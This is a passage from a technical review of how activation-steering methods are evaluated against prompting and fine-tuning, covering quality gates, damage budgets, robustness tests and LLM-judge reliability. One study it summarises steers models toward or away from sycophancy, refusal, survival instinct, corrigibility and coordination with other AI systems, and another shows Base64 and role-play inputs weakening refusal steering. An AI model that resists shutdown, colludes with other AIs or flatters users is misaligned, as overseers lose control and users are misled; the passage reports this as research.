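*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* introduces CCS, which is meant to remove from a steering vector whatever the target concept shares with other concepts. To test it, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues steered three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters toward five personality traits and seven emotions. An LLM judge rated each answer for the trait or emotion, fluency, and adherence to the task. The researchers tried strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and reported the strongest effect among settings that scored at least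 85 out of 100 for both fluency and adherence.

They write that "nothing makes 85 special," and they repeated the selection with other cutoffs. The table shows the average gain over the unmodified models. Linear-AcT is a competing method that transforms the model's internal state at several layers.

| Target and method | Gate 75 | Gate 80 | Gate 85 | Gate 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, CCS | +340% | +331% | +321% | +276% |
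| Emotion, difference of means | +274% | +263% | +236% | +180% |
| Emotion, Linear-AcT | +161% | +161% | +161% | +158% |
| Personality, CCS | +33% | +29% | +29% | +17% |
| Personality, difference of means | +22% | +20% | +18% | +18% |
| Personality, Linear-AcT | +24% | +24% | +24% | +25% |

CCS leads at every gate for emotions, but for personality its gain falls by about half as the gate tightens from 75 to 90, and Linear-AcT overtakes it. Methods with strong effects generally lose the most gain under a tighter gate, while those that barely change the text lose almost none.

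Part of the change at 90 comes from missing data. On Gemma, no Linear-AcT strength met this gate for one of the five traits, so the method's average covers only the other four. Its score could rise under a stricter gate only because that trait dropped out, since a stricter gate removes options and cannot raise the average for a fixed set of traits. A developer who needs all five traits would want the missing one to count as a failure.

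Xenos and colleagues applied a gate, a minimum score for fluency and relevance, to AxBench concepts and compared methods only on concepts for which every method had a setting that passed. This makes the averages comparable but can leave few concepts. With no gate, CCS gained 404% over the unmodified models on 50 concepts, while its closest rival gained 198%. With a gate of 1.6 out of 2, 11 concepts remained, and the gains were 91% and 87%. With a gate of 1.7, no concepts remained. The main AxBench result uses no gate, so it is the one most favorable to CCS.

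The analysis of different gates leaves out prompting, which the experimenters tested with one fixed instruction. Their main results imply an average gain on personality of about 18% for prompting, compared with 29% for CCS at a gate of 85. At a gate of 90, CCS gains only 17%, so prompting would do about as well if its answers also met that gate. The comparison also favors steering, because the experimenters chose the steering strength using the same answers they used for the reported score.

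### Matching target success and comparing the damage

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, held something close to target success constant. They used a concept score, which measures how closely the model's internal state points in the steering direction:

concept score = (h · s) / ‖h‖

Here h is the state, ‖h‖ is its length, and s is the steering direction scaled to length 1. A score of 1 means the state points exactly along s, and a score of 0 means it is at a right angle to s.

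Two methods can reach the same score but leave the state with different lengths. Suppose the steering direction is (1, 0), the state is (0, 4), and the target score is 0.6. Adding 3 times the steering direction gives (3, 4), which has length 5 and a score of 3/5. Rotating the state without changing its length gives (2.4, 3.2), which has length 4 and a score of 2.4/4. Both results point the same way, but rotation reduces the second number from 4 to 3.2, and that number may carry information the model needs for the rest of its answer.

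Aparin and Gaintseva compared these operations on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using truthfulness and toxicity data and two sentiment datasets. At high concept scores, rotation made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text and reduced their MMLU accuracy more than addition did. They then lengthened the rotated state by 20% without changing its direction. At a concept score of 0.7, this improved perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity scores by at most about 2.5 percentage points. They suggest that a fixed-length state has less room for other information when the target concept takes up more of it, but the experiment does not test that explanation directly.

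This design isolates one cause of damage well, because the two operations produce exactly the same direction. It is less useful for choosing a method, because the concept score measures the model's internal state and a developer cares about its answers. Methods with equal concept scores did not always do equally well on the tasks. Prompting is also hard to include, because a prompt has no parameter that sets the concept score to a chosen value.

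### A budget on ability tests

Raj built a complete selection procedure around a damage budget. It aimed to change a behavior as much as possible with a difference-of-means vector without lowering the score on any of three ability tests by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The tests were MMLU, the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. The experiment used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. It covered seven behaviors: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Raj tried to both strengthen and weaken each behavior on each model, for 56 combinations of model, behavior and direction.

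Raj split the examples of each behavior into separate sets for building the vector, choosing its settings and running the final test. Each example offers two answers, and the behavior score is the probability the model assigns to the one that shows the behavior. Raj used this score alone to choose the layer. At that layer, Raj ran the ability tests at strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, discarded the strengths that exceeded the damage budget, and kept the remaining strength with the largest behavior change in the intended direction.

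A strength had to meet the budget with some statistical confidence. Raj resampled the test questions 10,000 times to estimate how much the measured accuracy change might vary by chance, then applied this rule to every test k:

Lₖ ≥ −ε

Here Lₖ is the lower 95% confidence bound on the change in accuracy, and ε is the budget. Suppose a setting appears to lower MMLU accuracy by 1 point, with a lower bound of −2.4 points on the change. It fails the 1-point budget, because the true loss could plausibly be larger than 1 point, but it passes the 3-point budget. If no strength was both useful and within budget, Raj set the strength to 0, which left the model unmodified.

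Raj then fixed the layer and strength and tested them on new questions. A setting passed if the lower confidence bound on its behavior change was above zero and its scores on all three ability tests stayed within the damage budget. If a setting failed, Raj did not choose another.

| Budget | Strength left at 0 | Nonzero settings | Survived | Share of nonzero settings | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
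| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The behavior changes held up on new questions. Across all nonzero settings, the probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones. The ability results were less dependable, especially under the tightest budget, 1 point. On new questions, 23 of the 24 nonzero settings under that budget still changed the behavior, but only 9 stayed within the budget. All 24 had met it on the ability questions used for selection.

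However, this does not show that the other 15 settings really cost more than a point. Raj cautions that the strict confidence bounds may explain part of the low survival rate, and a rough calculation supports this. MMLU and HellaSwag each had 1,500 questions in the final test. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of them, half for better and half for worse, so that its true accuracy stays the same. The margin of error is then

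1.96 × √(0.05 / 1,500) ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1 percentage points. Such a harmless setting would fail a 1-point budget about half the time on a single test, and it has to pass three. It would almost always pass a 3-point budget. Some of the jump in survival from 1 to 3 points may therefore reflect the number of questions more than the damage from steering. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions.

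The results also varied between models, with 8 of 14 settings staying within the 3-point budget for Mistral and 12 of 14 for Qwen2.5. The test closest to the limit was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and often HellaSwag for the other models. Settings could therefore have met a budget on MMLU alone while doing too much damage on other tests.

Raj also checked that the vectors did more than disrupt the model. For each setting, Raj generated random vectors and adjusted their strength until they disturbed the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did. At that strength, the random vectors barely changed the target behavior. This test, too, holds the side effect constant and compares target success.

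Raj's procedure may underestimate what steering can do within a budget, because choosing the layer before measuring ability can miss a layer where the vector has a slightly weaker effect but does much less damage. Raj also applies the procedure to only one steering method, so the results don't rank steering against prompting or fine-tuning, though the same procedure would work for all three.

### What the budget did not protect

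A budget limits damage only on the tests it includes. Raj's settings under the 3-point budget lost an average of 10.24 points on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test mentioned earlier. Raj used only 64 problems, so one answer changes a score by about 1.6 points. The result for any single setting is therefore weak evidence, but the average over all 56 settings is more informative. Perplexity on Wikipedia text also rose by 6.6% on average, and rose more for vectors that were larger relative to the model's internal state.

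One likely reason for the difference is that an MMLU question needs only a single choice, while a math problem needs a chain of correct steps. Steering can disturb every step, and one mistake may make the answer wrong. A developer who wants a model for math should therefore include a math test in the damage budget rather than rely on general knowledge questions.

The same gap affects target success. Raj used two-answer questions to choose the settings, then had the models write free-text answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviors. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rated how strongly each answer showed the behavior, from 0 to 4.

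| Behavior | Steered to reduce it | Not steered | Steered to increase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering could either increase or reduce sycophancy. It could reduce refusal but not increase it, and steering in either direction slightly increased hallucination. A setting can thus pass a strict multiple-choice test and still fail to give a developer control over written answers.

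The free-text scores also leave out the worst failures, which were answers still running after 4,096 tokens. Raj removed these along with the matching answers from the other two conditions. This affected 12 of the 288 prompts, all from Llama 3.1, including 7 of the 24 on which steering was meant to reduce refusal. A chatbot answer that runs on like this is a serious loss of quality, but a floor on the average rating would miss it if the judge never saw the answer.

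### Stress-testing one frozen setting

New questions of the same kind are a fairly easy test, since users may also write in another language, ask the model to play a role, or put their request in an unusual format. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering still works under these conditions in *FaithSteer-BENCH*. They chose one strength for each method on separate calibration data, then kept it fixed.

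Each frozen setting faces three gates. The first requires the model to show enough of the target behavior, to improve enough on the unmodified model, and to do so consistently across inputs. The second limits the loss on general ability tests. The third compares the average probability of the target answer under stress with its value on ordinary inputs:

retention = probability under stress / probability on ordinary inputs

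The third gate uses the lowest retention across the stress tests, so good results on some tests can't offset a failure on another.

Ding and colleagues report the full set of verdicts for refusal, using two steering methods, difference of means and inference-time intervention, on four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. All eight combinations failed the first gate. Difference of means passed the ability gate on all four models, and inference-time intervention passed it on none. Only difference of means on Gemma 7B passed the stress gate.

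These pass-or-fail verdicts do not show how close a method came to passing. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, difference of means failed the first gate even though it raised the average probability of the refusing answer from 0.65 to 0.77. A developer with lower requirements might find that improvement useful.

Gemma also passed the robustness test largely because its probability of the target answer was lower on ordinary inputs, which left less room for it to fall. In the worst stress test, which encoded the input in Base64 (a format that turns text into strings of letters and digits), that probability fell from 0.58 to 0.48, a retention of 0.83. On the Llama model, it fell from 0.77 to 0.51, a retention of 0.66. Both models ended close to 0.5, about what guessing between two answers would give. Small models may be unable to read Base64, in which case they would guess with or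 without steering, so this test is weak evidence that steering itself is fragile.

Changes in the surrounding prompt are more relevant to normal use, and their effects were mixed. Role-play instructions lowered the probability of the target answer from 0.78 to 0.67 for hallucination on the smaller Llama model with difference of means. They raised that probability from 0.75 to 0.86 for refusal on the larger Llama model. A setting that works on ordinary inputs can therefore have a weaker or stronger effect when the prompt changes, and a developer who needs predictable control should test for both.

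Ding and colleagues, unlike Raj, chose the strength that gave the most control and considered the loss of ability only afterward. Inference-time intervention failed the ability gate at that strength but might have passed at a lower one, so the results apply only to the settings tested. The researchers acknowledge that one fixed setting does not show the full trade-off.

### Giving every method the same search

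A floor is only fair if each method has a reasonable chance of meeting it. In the running example, fine-tuning wins at a quality floor of 0.80 because the experimenter tested the light version, F1. If the experimenter had trained only the heavy version, F2, that choice would have made fine-tuning fail the floor, and prompting would have won.

The experiments above mostly search over steering strengths. Xenos and colleagues compare the results with a single prompt, while neither Raj nor Ding and colleagues test prompting or fine-tuning. Heyman and Vandeputte match steering to prompting's coherence but keep the prompt's setting fixed. This evidence is therefore more useful for distinguishing good steering methods from poor ones than for ranking prompting, steering and fine-tuning.

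A fuller comparison could use Raj's procedure for all three methods. The experimenter would write several prompts, train adapters for different numbers of steps or rescale them afterward, and try several steering strengths. Each method would get a similar number of attempts, and the same damage budget, measured on the same ability tests, would apply to every attempt. The experimenter would then choose one setting per method, freeze it, and compare the three on new questions, including free-text tasks like those in the intended application.

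## Experiments that sweep the strength and compare whole curves

If experimenters don't know how much quality a developer needs, they can test each method over its whole range of strengths and plot target success against side effects. A method with many settings then appears as a curve, and a method with one setting appears as a point.

In the running example, joining steering's three points with straight lines gives such a curve. At prompting's target success of 0.60, the steering curve has a quality of 0.80, compared with 0.95 for prompting. At light fine-tuning's success of 0.65, steering's quality is 0.75, compared with 0.85 for light fine-tuning. At heavy fine-tuning's success of 0.75, both have a quality of 0.60. Steering therefore never has higher quality than another method at that method's level of success, but only steering reaches target success above 0.75.

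### How SteerScope adds up side effects

Yang and colleagues released the SteerScope evaluation suite in October 2026 and used it to test 23 methods on the instruction-tuned 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models. They ran 17 of the steering methods at 14 strengths each and FLAS at five. They ran the two prompting methods, LoRA, LoReFT and full fine-tuning at one setting each. Most methods covered 500 concepts, but full fine-tuning again covered only 20 because of its cost.

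The suite has eleven measures of side effects:

| Area | Measures |
|---|---|
| Language | Relevance to the instruction; fluency |
| Ability | MMLU; language understanding; easy mathematics problems; following instructions that a program can check |
| Safety and reliability | Unsafe answers to harmful requests; refusals of harmless requests; social bias in ambiguous questions; social bias in clear questions; truthfulness |

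To put these on one scale, Yang and colleagues compared each score with the unmodified model's score on the same questions and divided the loss by the measure's range:

damage = (score before − score after) / range

They reversed the sign for measures such as bias, where a lower score is better. A drop from 1.9 to 1.7 on the judge's 0-to-2 scale counts as damage of 0.1, as does a drop from 60% to 50% on MMLU. The composite side effect is the unweighted average of the eleven damage scores, so an improvement on one measure can offset a loss on another.

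Dividing by the full range understates some kinds of damage. A model that falls from 60% on a four-option exam to the 25% expected from guessing has lost everything the exam can measure, but its damage score is only 0.35. A model that writes gibberish may score better on safety, because gibberish rarely contains usable instructions for a crime. Both problems probably make very strong steering look less harmful than it is.

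### What the SteerScope curves show

For most methods, target success and composite damage rose together as the strength increased. On both models, no steering method beat the tailored prompt on target success without doing more composite damage. At the strength with the best AxBench-style score, A-PSR gained 1.20 points of target success on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite damage of 0.11 and 0.12 respectively.

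A loss of 0.12 means that the eleven measures worsened by an average of 12% of their ranges. AxBench doesn't measure much of that damage. On a subset of 50 concepts, A-PSR's losses on the larger model were about 0.10 for relevance and 0.05 for fluency. If those figures are typical, the other nine measures must have lost an average of about 0.13. A method can therefore beat prompting on AxBench's composite score and still do more damage overall.

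FLAS also did worse here than in Jin and colleagues' AxBench results, where it beat prompting. On the smaller model, it improved the AxBench-style score by 0.62, compared with 0.84 for the tailored prompt. This may be because Yang and colleagues used a smaller training set, with only 500 concepts.

The amount of data per concept also matters. With 144 training examples for each concept, LoRA improved the larger model's AxBench-style score by 0.69. With 24 examples, in a slightly different test, LoRA improved the score by only 0.09, while A-PSR still improved it by 0.91. A developer with few examples would therefore see a much wider gap between steering and fine-tuning than one with many.

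### Changing the prompt also moves along a trade-off

The scores below are for the 9-billion-parameter model, averaged over English instructions for 50 concepts. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Method | Gain in target success | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| Prompt with one fixed sentence | 1.453 | 0.514 | −0.026 |
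| LoRA | 0.819 | 0.187 | 0.105 |
| LoReFT | 1.225 | 0.389 | 0.130 |
| A-PSR | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 |
| FLAS | 1.150 | 0.412 | 0.183 |
| Difference of means | 0.457 | 0.379 | 0.138 |

On the larger model, the fixed sentence gains much more target success than the tailored prompt but loses far more relevance, so neither dominates, whereas the tailored prompt dominates on the smaller model. This is probably because the fixed sentence tells the model to mention the concept "even if it is not related to the question", which the larger model seems to take literally.

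The fixed sentence also raises target success slightly more than A-PSR does at its selected strength, though stronger settings of A-PSR might raise it further. Steering has the advantage that a developer can increase its strength gradually, but someone who wrote ten prompts, from a gentle suggestion to a blunt order, might also get something close to a curve.

A composite score can hide this choice. In a separate test on the larger model, the two prompts improved the AxBench-style score by 1.062 and 1.061, although they suit different developers.

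### Does the result depend on the weights?

Equal weights are an arbitrary choice, so Yang and colleagues checked whether other weights would change the result. To illustrate their check with two side effects, suppose a steering setting has higher target success than a prompt. The prompt has a damage of 0.02 on relevance and 0.06 on mathematics, and the steering setting has 0.10 and 0.01. With equal weights, the composite damage is 0.04 for the prompt and 0.055 for steering, so steering does not dominate. With weights of 0.2 on relevance and 0.8 on mathematics, the composite damage is 0.052 for the prompt and 0.028 for steering, so steering dominates. Steering dominates whenever the weight on relevance is below about 0.38. If every split of the weights is equally likely, the prompt is undominated in about 62% of cases.

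Yang and colleagues did the same with eleven weights that add up to 1. They drew a million random sets of weights and, for each set, recalculated the composite damage of every setting of every method. They then looked for any setting with both higher target success and lower composite damage than the tailored prompt. If there was none, they counted the prompt as undominated. They repeated this with three ways of drawing the weights:

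| Kind of weighting | Undominated, 2B | Undominated, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Every combination equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Most weight on a few side effects | 88.61% | 92.07% |

Equal weighting did not produce the result by itself. The last row is the most relevant to a developer with a specialized product, such as a mathematics tutor, who cares about two or three of the measures and very little about the rest. In roughly a tenth of such cases, some other setting was better than the tailored prompt on both counts. But these percentages describe random weights, so they are a poor guide to how many real developers would be better off with another method. The check also uses the same eleven measures and scores, so it cannot correct for a side effect that nobody measured.

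Being undominated is a fairly low bar. A prompt that barely changed the model would also be undominated, since almost nothing could do less damage. In the running example, five of the six points are undominated, including S3 with its quality of 0.30. The tailored prompt is well above this bar, because it combines low damage with a gain of about one point out of two. But a developer who needs a gain of 1.3 on the larger model can't use it.

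Yang and colleagues also ranked the methods on each side effect separately. The rankings did not fully agree, though they agreed more on the larger model than on the smaller one. The ranking for refusals of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others, possibly because a heavily steered model talks about its concept whatever the request is, and so seldom refuses. A developer worried about one side effect would learn more from that measure's own curve than from the composite.

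### Adding a concept and removing one

SteerScope only tests adding concepts to an answer. Macocco and colleagues compared methods on both adding concepts and removing toxic language, and the ranking of the methods reversed between the two tasks.

The experimenters used four models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained to follow requests. In the first task, the model had to include one of 60 everyday concepts, such as carrots, in its response to an open prompt such as "Tell a story". In the second, it had to avoid toxic language when given prompts designed to provoke it. The experimenters compared simple prompts, LoRA and three steering methods: difference of means, inference-time intervention and Linear-AcT. An LLM judge, which they checked against human ratings, scored the results.

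Prompting and LoRA were better than steering at adding concepts, and their text was both more relevant to the concept and more fluent. When steering worked on a base model, it often made the text repeat itself, as in "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. On instruction-tuned models, steered answers mostly stayed fluent and followed the prompt, but they mentioned the concept hardly more often than the unmodified model's answers did.

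All three steering methods scored better than prompting and LoRA at removing toxicity, often by a wide margin. AxBench tests only adding concepts, so this is good evidence that its ranking doesn't apply generally. It is weaker evidence that steering is better for removal, because toxicity was the only thing the experimenters tried to remove, and they acknowledge that more sophisticated prompts might work better than their simple ones. The judge also often failed to rate how well these answers followed the prompt, so it is unclear how much steering degraded them. This matters because text that has broken down into repetition may be harmless only because it is meaningless.

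The result for instruction-tuned models needs similar care, because Macocco and colleagues report one score for each combination of model and method, not a curve over strengths. A strength that works on the base model may be too low for the instruction-tuned one. A-PSR greatly changed the behavior of the Gemma models in SteerScope, which are also instruction-tuned. Difference of means changed it much less, even at its best strength, so instruction-tuned models may mainly resist simpler steering methods.

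### Combining prompting and steering

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested using a prompt and a steering vector together on summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. They used difference-of-means vectors at strengths from −5 to 5 to steer 13 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, toward or away from a topic, positive sentiment, simple language or toxicity. For comparison, they wrote prompts that encouraged or discouraged each property.

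The table gives two of the measures for news summaries by the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters). Sentiment scores range from −1 to 1.

| Setting | Focus on the topic | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Encouraging prompt | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Steering, strength 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Steering, strength 2 | 0.25 | 0.79 |

At strength 1, steering was about as effective as prompting, and at strength 2 it was far more effective. On larger models, the two methods were about equally effective. Prompting had almost no effect on the quality of the summaries, while steering beyond a strength of 2 damaged it on every model. The damage began with invented facts. A model steered toward positive sentiment might report good news that was not in the article. At higher strengths, the summaries broke down into repeated words.

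Combining prompting with steering gave stronger control than either method alone. With the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, an encouraging prompt plus steering at strength 0.5 moved sentiment by about 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for the same shift. Braun and colleagues conclude that the combination offers the best balance between control and quality, provided the strength stays moderate. They also report that it can damage quality more than steering alone at the same strength, especially at strengths above 1. These findings are compatible because adding a prompt lets a developer reach the same sentiment with a weaker vector.

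The size of the benefit is less clear. Their curves for sentiment on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model show little loss of quality up to a strength of 1.5, so there may be little damage to avoid. The evidence is stronger for toxicity, where steering alone produced toxic summaries only at strengths that also severely degraded the text. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, steering combined with a prompt produced them at moderate strengths. Sprejer and colleagues also found that adding a prompt to Auto Steer improved every score on the smaller model they tested. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic quality scores in their summary experiments may miss some invented facts.

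In the summary experiments, larger models were easier to steer and were damaged less, which differs from what Macocco and colleagues found. The tasks differ a lot, since making a summary more cheerful is a smaller change than putting carrots into an unrelated story, but nobody has yet shown that this explains the different results.

Braun and colleagues also tried switching the steering off for any token whose internal state already showed enough of the target property. This reduced the damage but also weakened the control. They report the comparison at only one strength, so weakening the steering on every token might have had the same effect. A sweep of strengths is needed to tell whether the method does less damage for the same amount of control.

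### What an expanded front establishes

In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) swept the steering strength. Their method, DSAS, multiplies the steering at each token by a number between 0 and 1. A small classifier sets this number by estimating how much the token's internal state resembles those from toxic text, so ordinary text should pass through almost unchanged. They combined DSAS with three existing steering methods on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, varied the overall strength from 0 to 10, and plotted toxicity against MMLU accuracy and against perplexity on Wikipedia.

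The curves with DSAS were consistently better than those without it, which no single pair of settings could have shown. The experimenters also selected the least toxic setting that kept perplexity within 5% and MMLU within 3% of the unmodified model's score. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, adding DSAS to the LinEAS method cut toxic answers from 6.5% to 2.3%, but perplexity rose from 14.8 to 15.5 and MMLU accuracy fell from 52.0% to 51.6%. Neither setting dominates the other, so this pair alone could not have shown that the front had moved.

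However, the measures of side effects on the axes favor DSAS. Wikipedia articles and exam questions contain little toxic language, so DSAS is mostly inactive on them. Good scores on these texts show that it leaves ordinary inputs alone, which is useful, but they don't show that the steered answers to toxic prompts make sense. In a demonstration that used bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxicity, a model had to continue a sentence about a monkey that eats bananas. With DSAS and a difference-of-means vector, the model avoided bananas by writing about a numbered text file.

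Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data, on a billion internal states of a language model. After adding a steering vector to a state, they mixed in noise and used the diffusion model to remove it in 20 steps, which moves the state back toward ones the language model normally has. They varied the steering strength and found that, at the same fluency, text generated with this correction usually expressed more of the target concept or personality trait than text generated without it.

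Comparing at equal fluency is sensible because the correction changes the effect of a given strength. In one pair of examples, the uncorrected vector had a strength of 2 and the corrected one a strength of 3, and both answers scored 34 out of 100 for fluency, which is too poor for most developers to use. A front can expand in a region where every setting is useless, so it matters whether the improvement extends to acceptable quality. The plots also leave out relevance and correctness.

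Neither set of plots includes prompting or fine-tuning, so an expanded front shows only that a new version of steering beats an older one on the plotted measures. In the running example, raising the quality of S2 from 0.70 to 0.80 would expand steering's front, but prompting and both fine-tuning points would remain undominated.

### Why weak steering may cost little

In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) model these curves mathematically. They argue that a weak steering vector changes behavior roughly in proportion to its strength, while the loss of ability grows with the square of the strength.

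For behavior, they score an aligned answer as +1 and a misaligned one as −1, and call the expected score B. They assume that steering moves the model's final internal state in a direction that separates aligned answers from misaligned ones. Then, for a steering strength r,

B(r) ≥ tanh(ar + arctanh B₀)

Here B₀ is the score without steering, and a measures how effectively each unit of strength separates the two kinds of answer. By the formula, each unit of strength adds at least 2a to the log-odds of an aligned answer. If B₀ is −0.5 and a is 0.5, a strength of 2.5 raises the guaranteed minimum score to about 0.6.

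The curve is nearly straight in the middle and flat at both ends. A model that almost never shows the target behavior starts on the flat part, so weak steering has little effect. This fits the toxicity results of Braun and colleagues, in which models trained to be safe hardly responded until the steering was strong enough to do damage. It may also help explain why prompts and steering work well together. When ar is 0.5, a model that starts at −0.9 gains 0.15, but a model that a prompt has moved to 0 gains 0.46.

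To model the loss of ability, Wolf and colleagues assume that steering affects unrelated questions at random, sometimes favoring the correct answer and sometimes a wrong one. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1. If steering doubles the odds on half the questions and halves them on the rest, the chances become 89% and 67%. The average is 77.8%, a loss of 2.2 points. If steering twice as strong multiplies or divides the odds by four, the average falls to 72.1%, a loss of 7.9 points. The loss grows faster than the steering strength because gains and losses cancel less completely as they get larger. Here, doubling the strength makes the loss about 3.6 times as large, close to the fourfold increase expected if the loss grew with the square of the strength.

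Their formal result is an upper limit on the probability of a correct answer:

P(r) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · c · (1 + k²r²/2))

P₀ is the probability without steering, k measures how strongly steering disturbs unrelated answers, and c is a number between 0 and 1, with smaller values making the limit looser. The result holds with a probability that depends on the number of likely answers, about 80% when there are ten. The limit falls toward zero at very high strengths, so in this theory steering can guarantee aligned answers only by making the model less and less useful.

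For weak steering, we can write the gain in behavior as G = gr and the loss of ability as L = qr², where g and q are constants. Eliminating r gives the shape of the trade-off curve:

L = (q/g²) · G²

At low strengths, where the approximation holds, doubling the gain quadruples the damage, and the method with the smaller q/g² does less damage for the same gain. At higher strengths, the approximation fails and the curves of two methods can cross.

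Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. They steered the base version away from harmful and racist answers and the chat version toward them, then measured accuracy on MMLU subjects and programming problems. The behavior scores followed the predicted S-shape, while ability peaked near zero strength and fell roughly as a parabola. A strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the behavior in every case, with a fairly small loss of ability.

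The theory describes the shapes of the behavior curves reasonably well after the fact, but it does not reliably predict how strong the steering should be. The experimenters drew the curves using the values of a that best matched the data, which were between 0.5 and 3. When they estimated a directly from the model's internal states, they got only 0.1 to 0.4. The two ranges for k were closer, at 0.33 to 0.66 for the fitted values and 0.1 to 0.4 for the direct estimates.

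The upper limit on ability is also too loose to prove any damage from weak steering. With P₀ at 0.8 and c at 0.25, the limit at zero strength is 0.94, well above the model's actual 0.8. If k is 0.5, the limit stays above 0.8 until the strength is almost 5. The evidence for the parabola at low strengths therefore comes mainly from Wolf and colleagues' observations. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* separately proves that, in a simplified setting, a model's prediction error on its training data rises with the square of the strength near zero, which supports the same shape.

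Some SteerScope results don't fit the assumption of a random push, under which the score would follow a parabola that peaks at zero strength and falls on both sides. Weak steering toward certain concepts slightly improved the smaller Gemma model's MMLU score, and reversing the vector removed the improvement or turned it into a loss. At least some steering vectors therefore affect unrelated abilities in a consistent direction, and their side effects at low strength can be roughly proportional to the strength.

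Experimenters also have no obvious shortcut for finding a good strength. *What Can We Actually Steer* (2025) compared 50 behaviors and found no meaningful relationship between how well steering worked and how far apart the two groups of examples were in the model's internal states. For now, experimenters have to measure each method's trade-off curve directly.

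## Studies that check the measurements against people

A trade-off curve is only as reliable as the scores it plots. In the experiments above, most scores for target success, relevance and fluency come from an LLM judge, and most of the rest come from perplexity or exam questions. A judge's random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of answers, but if it consistently overrates one method, it can change how the methods rank. Anyone who publishes such a curve should also report how they checked the scores.

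### How closely a judge matched human ratings

Macocco and colleagues used OLMo 2 32B, an open model, to rate each text 0, 1 or 2 on each measure. To check it, the researchers themselves rated 1,200 texts from the experiments on adding a concept and 200 from those on removing toxicity. They followed the judge's instructions and did not know which model or method had produced each text. (Twelve of the 1,200 texts are missing from the counts below.)

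| Measure | Same rating | One point apart | Two points apart | Linear kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 992 | 141 | 55 | 0.779 |
| Fluency | 1,004 | 169 | 15 | 0.620 |
| Instruction following | 817 | 326 | 45 | 0.456 |
| Toxicity removed | 172 | 28 | 0 | 0.856 |

Linear kappa measures agreement after allowing for luck:

kappa = 1 − (average gap between the two ratings) / (average gap expected by chance)

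The chance gap is the gap we would see if we paired each human rating with the judge's rating of a randomly chosen text. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose people and a judge each rate half the texts 0 and half 2, and they agree on 90% of them. The average gap is 0.2, the chance gap is 1, and kappa is 0.8. Now suppose each rates 90% of the texts 2 and the other 10% 0, again agreeing on 90%. The average gap is still 0.2, but the chance gap is only 0.36 because raters who give most texts the same rating often agree by chance. Kappa therefore falls to 0.44.

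Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, which explains why it is lower for fluency than for concept presence, even though the judge and the researchers gave the same fluency rating slightly more often. Their ratings differed by an average of 0.17 points for fluency and 0.21 for concept presence. The gaps expected by chance, calculated from the kappas, were about 0.44 and 0.96, so the fluency ratings must have been much more alike.

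The low figure for instruction following has a more specific cause. In 176 cases the researchers gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2, and most of these texts elaborated on the instruction without carrying it out. For example, one model responded to "Explain a belief" by defining the word "belief". The published instructions ask for a 1 when a text only specifies the instruction further, so the researchers followed them more closely than the judge did. Without these disagreements, the average gap would fall from 0.35 to 0.20, about the same as for the concept. But this mistake always raises the score, so the judge will overrate the relevance of any method that often produces such texts.

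The researchers also all rated the same 30 further texts, and their average kappa with each other was 0.82. The judge's kappa was close to this for the concept and higher for toxicity, though 30 texts is a small sample and 0.82 is an average over several measures. Raters who helped design the experiment may also agree more than ordinary users would. The kappas pool all the methods, so they don't show whether the judge agrees with people equally well on steered and prompted text.

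### What a small check can support

Yang and colleagues report a much smaller check of AxBench's judge, GPT-4o-mini. Five people each rated 30 outputs from six methods on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The correlation was 0.58 between the judge and people, and 0.57 between one person and another. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

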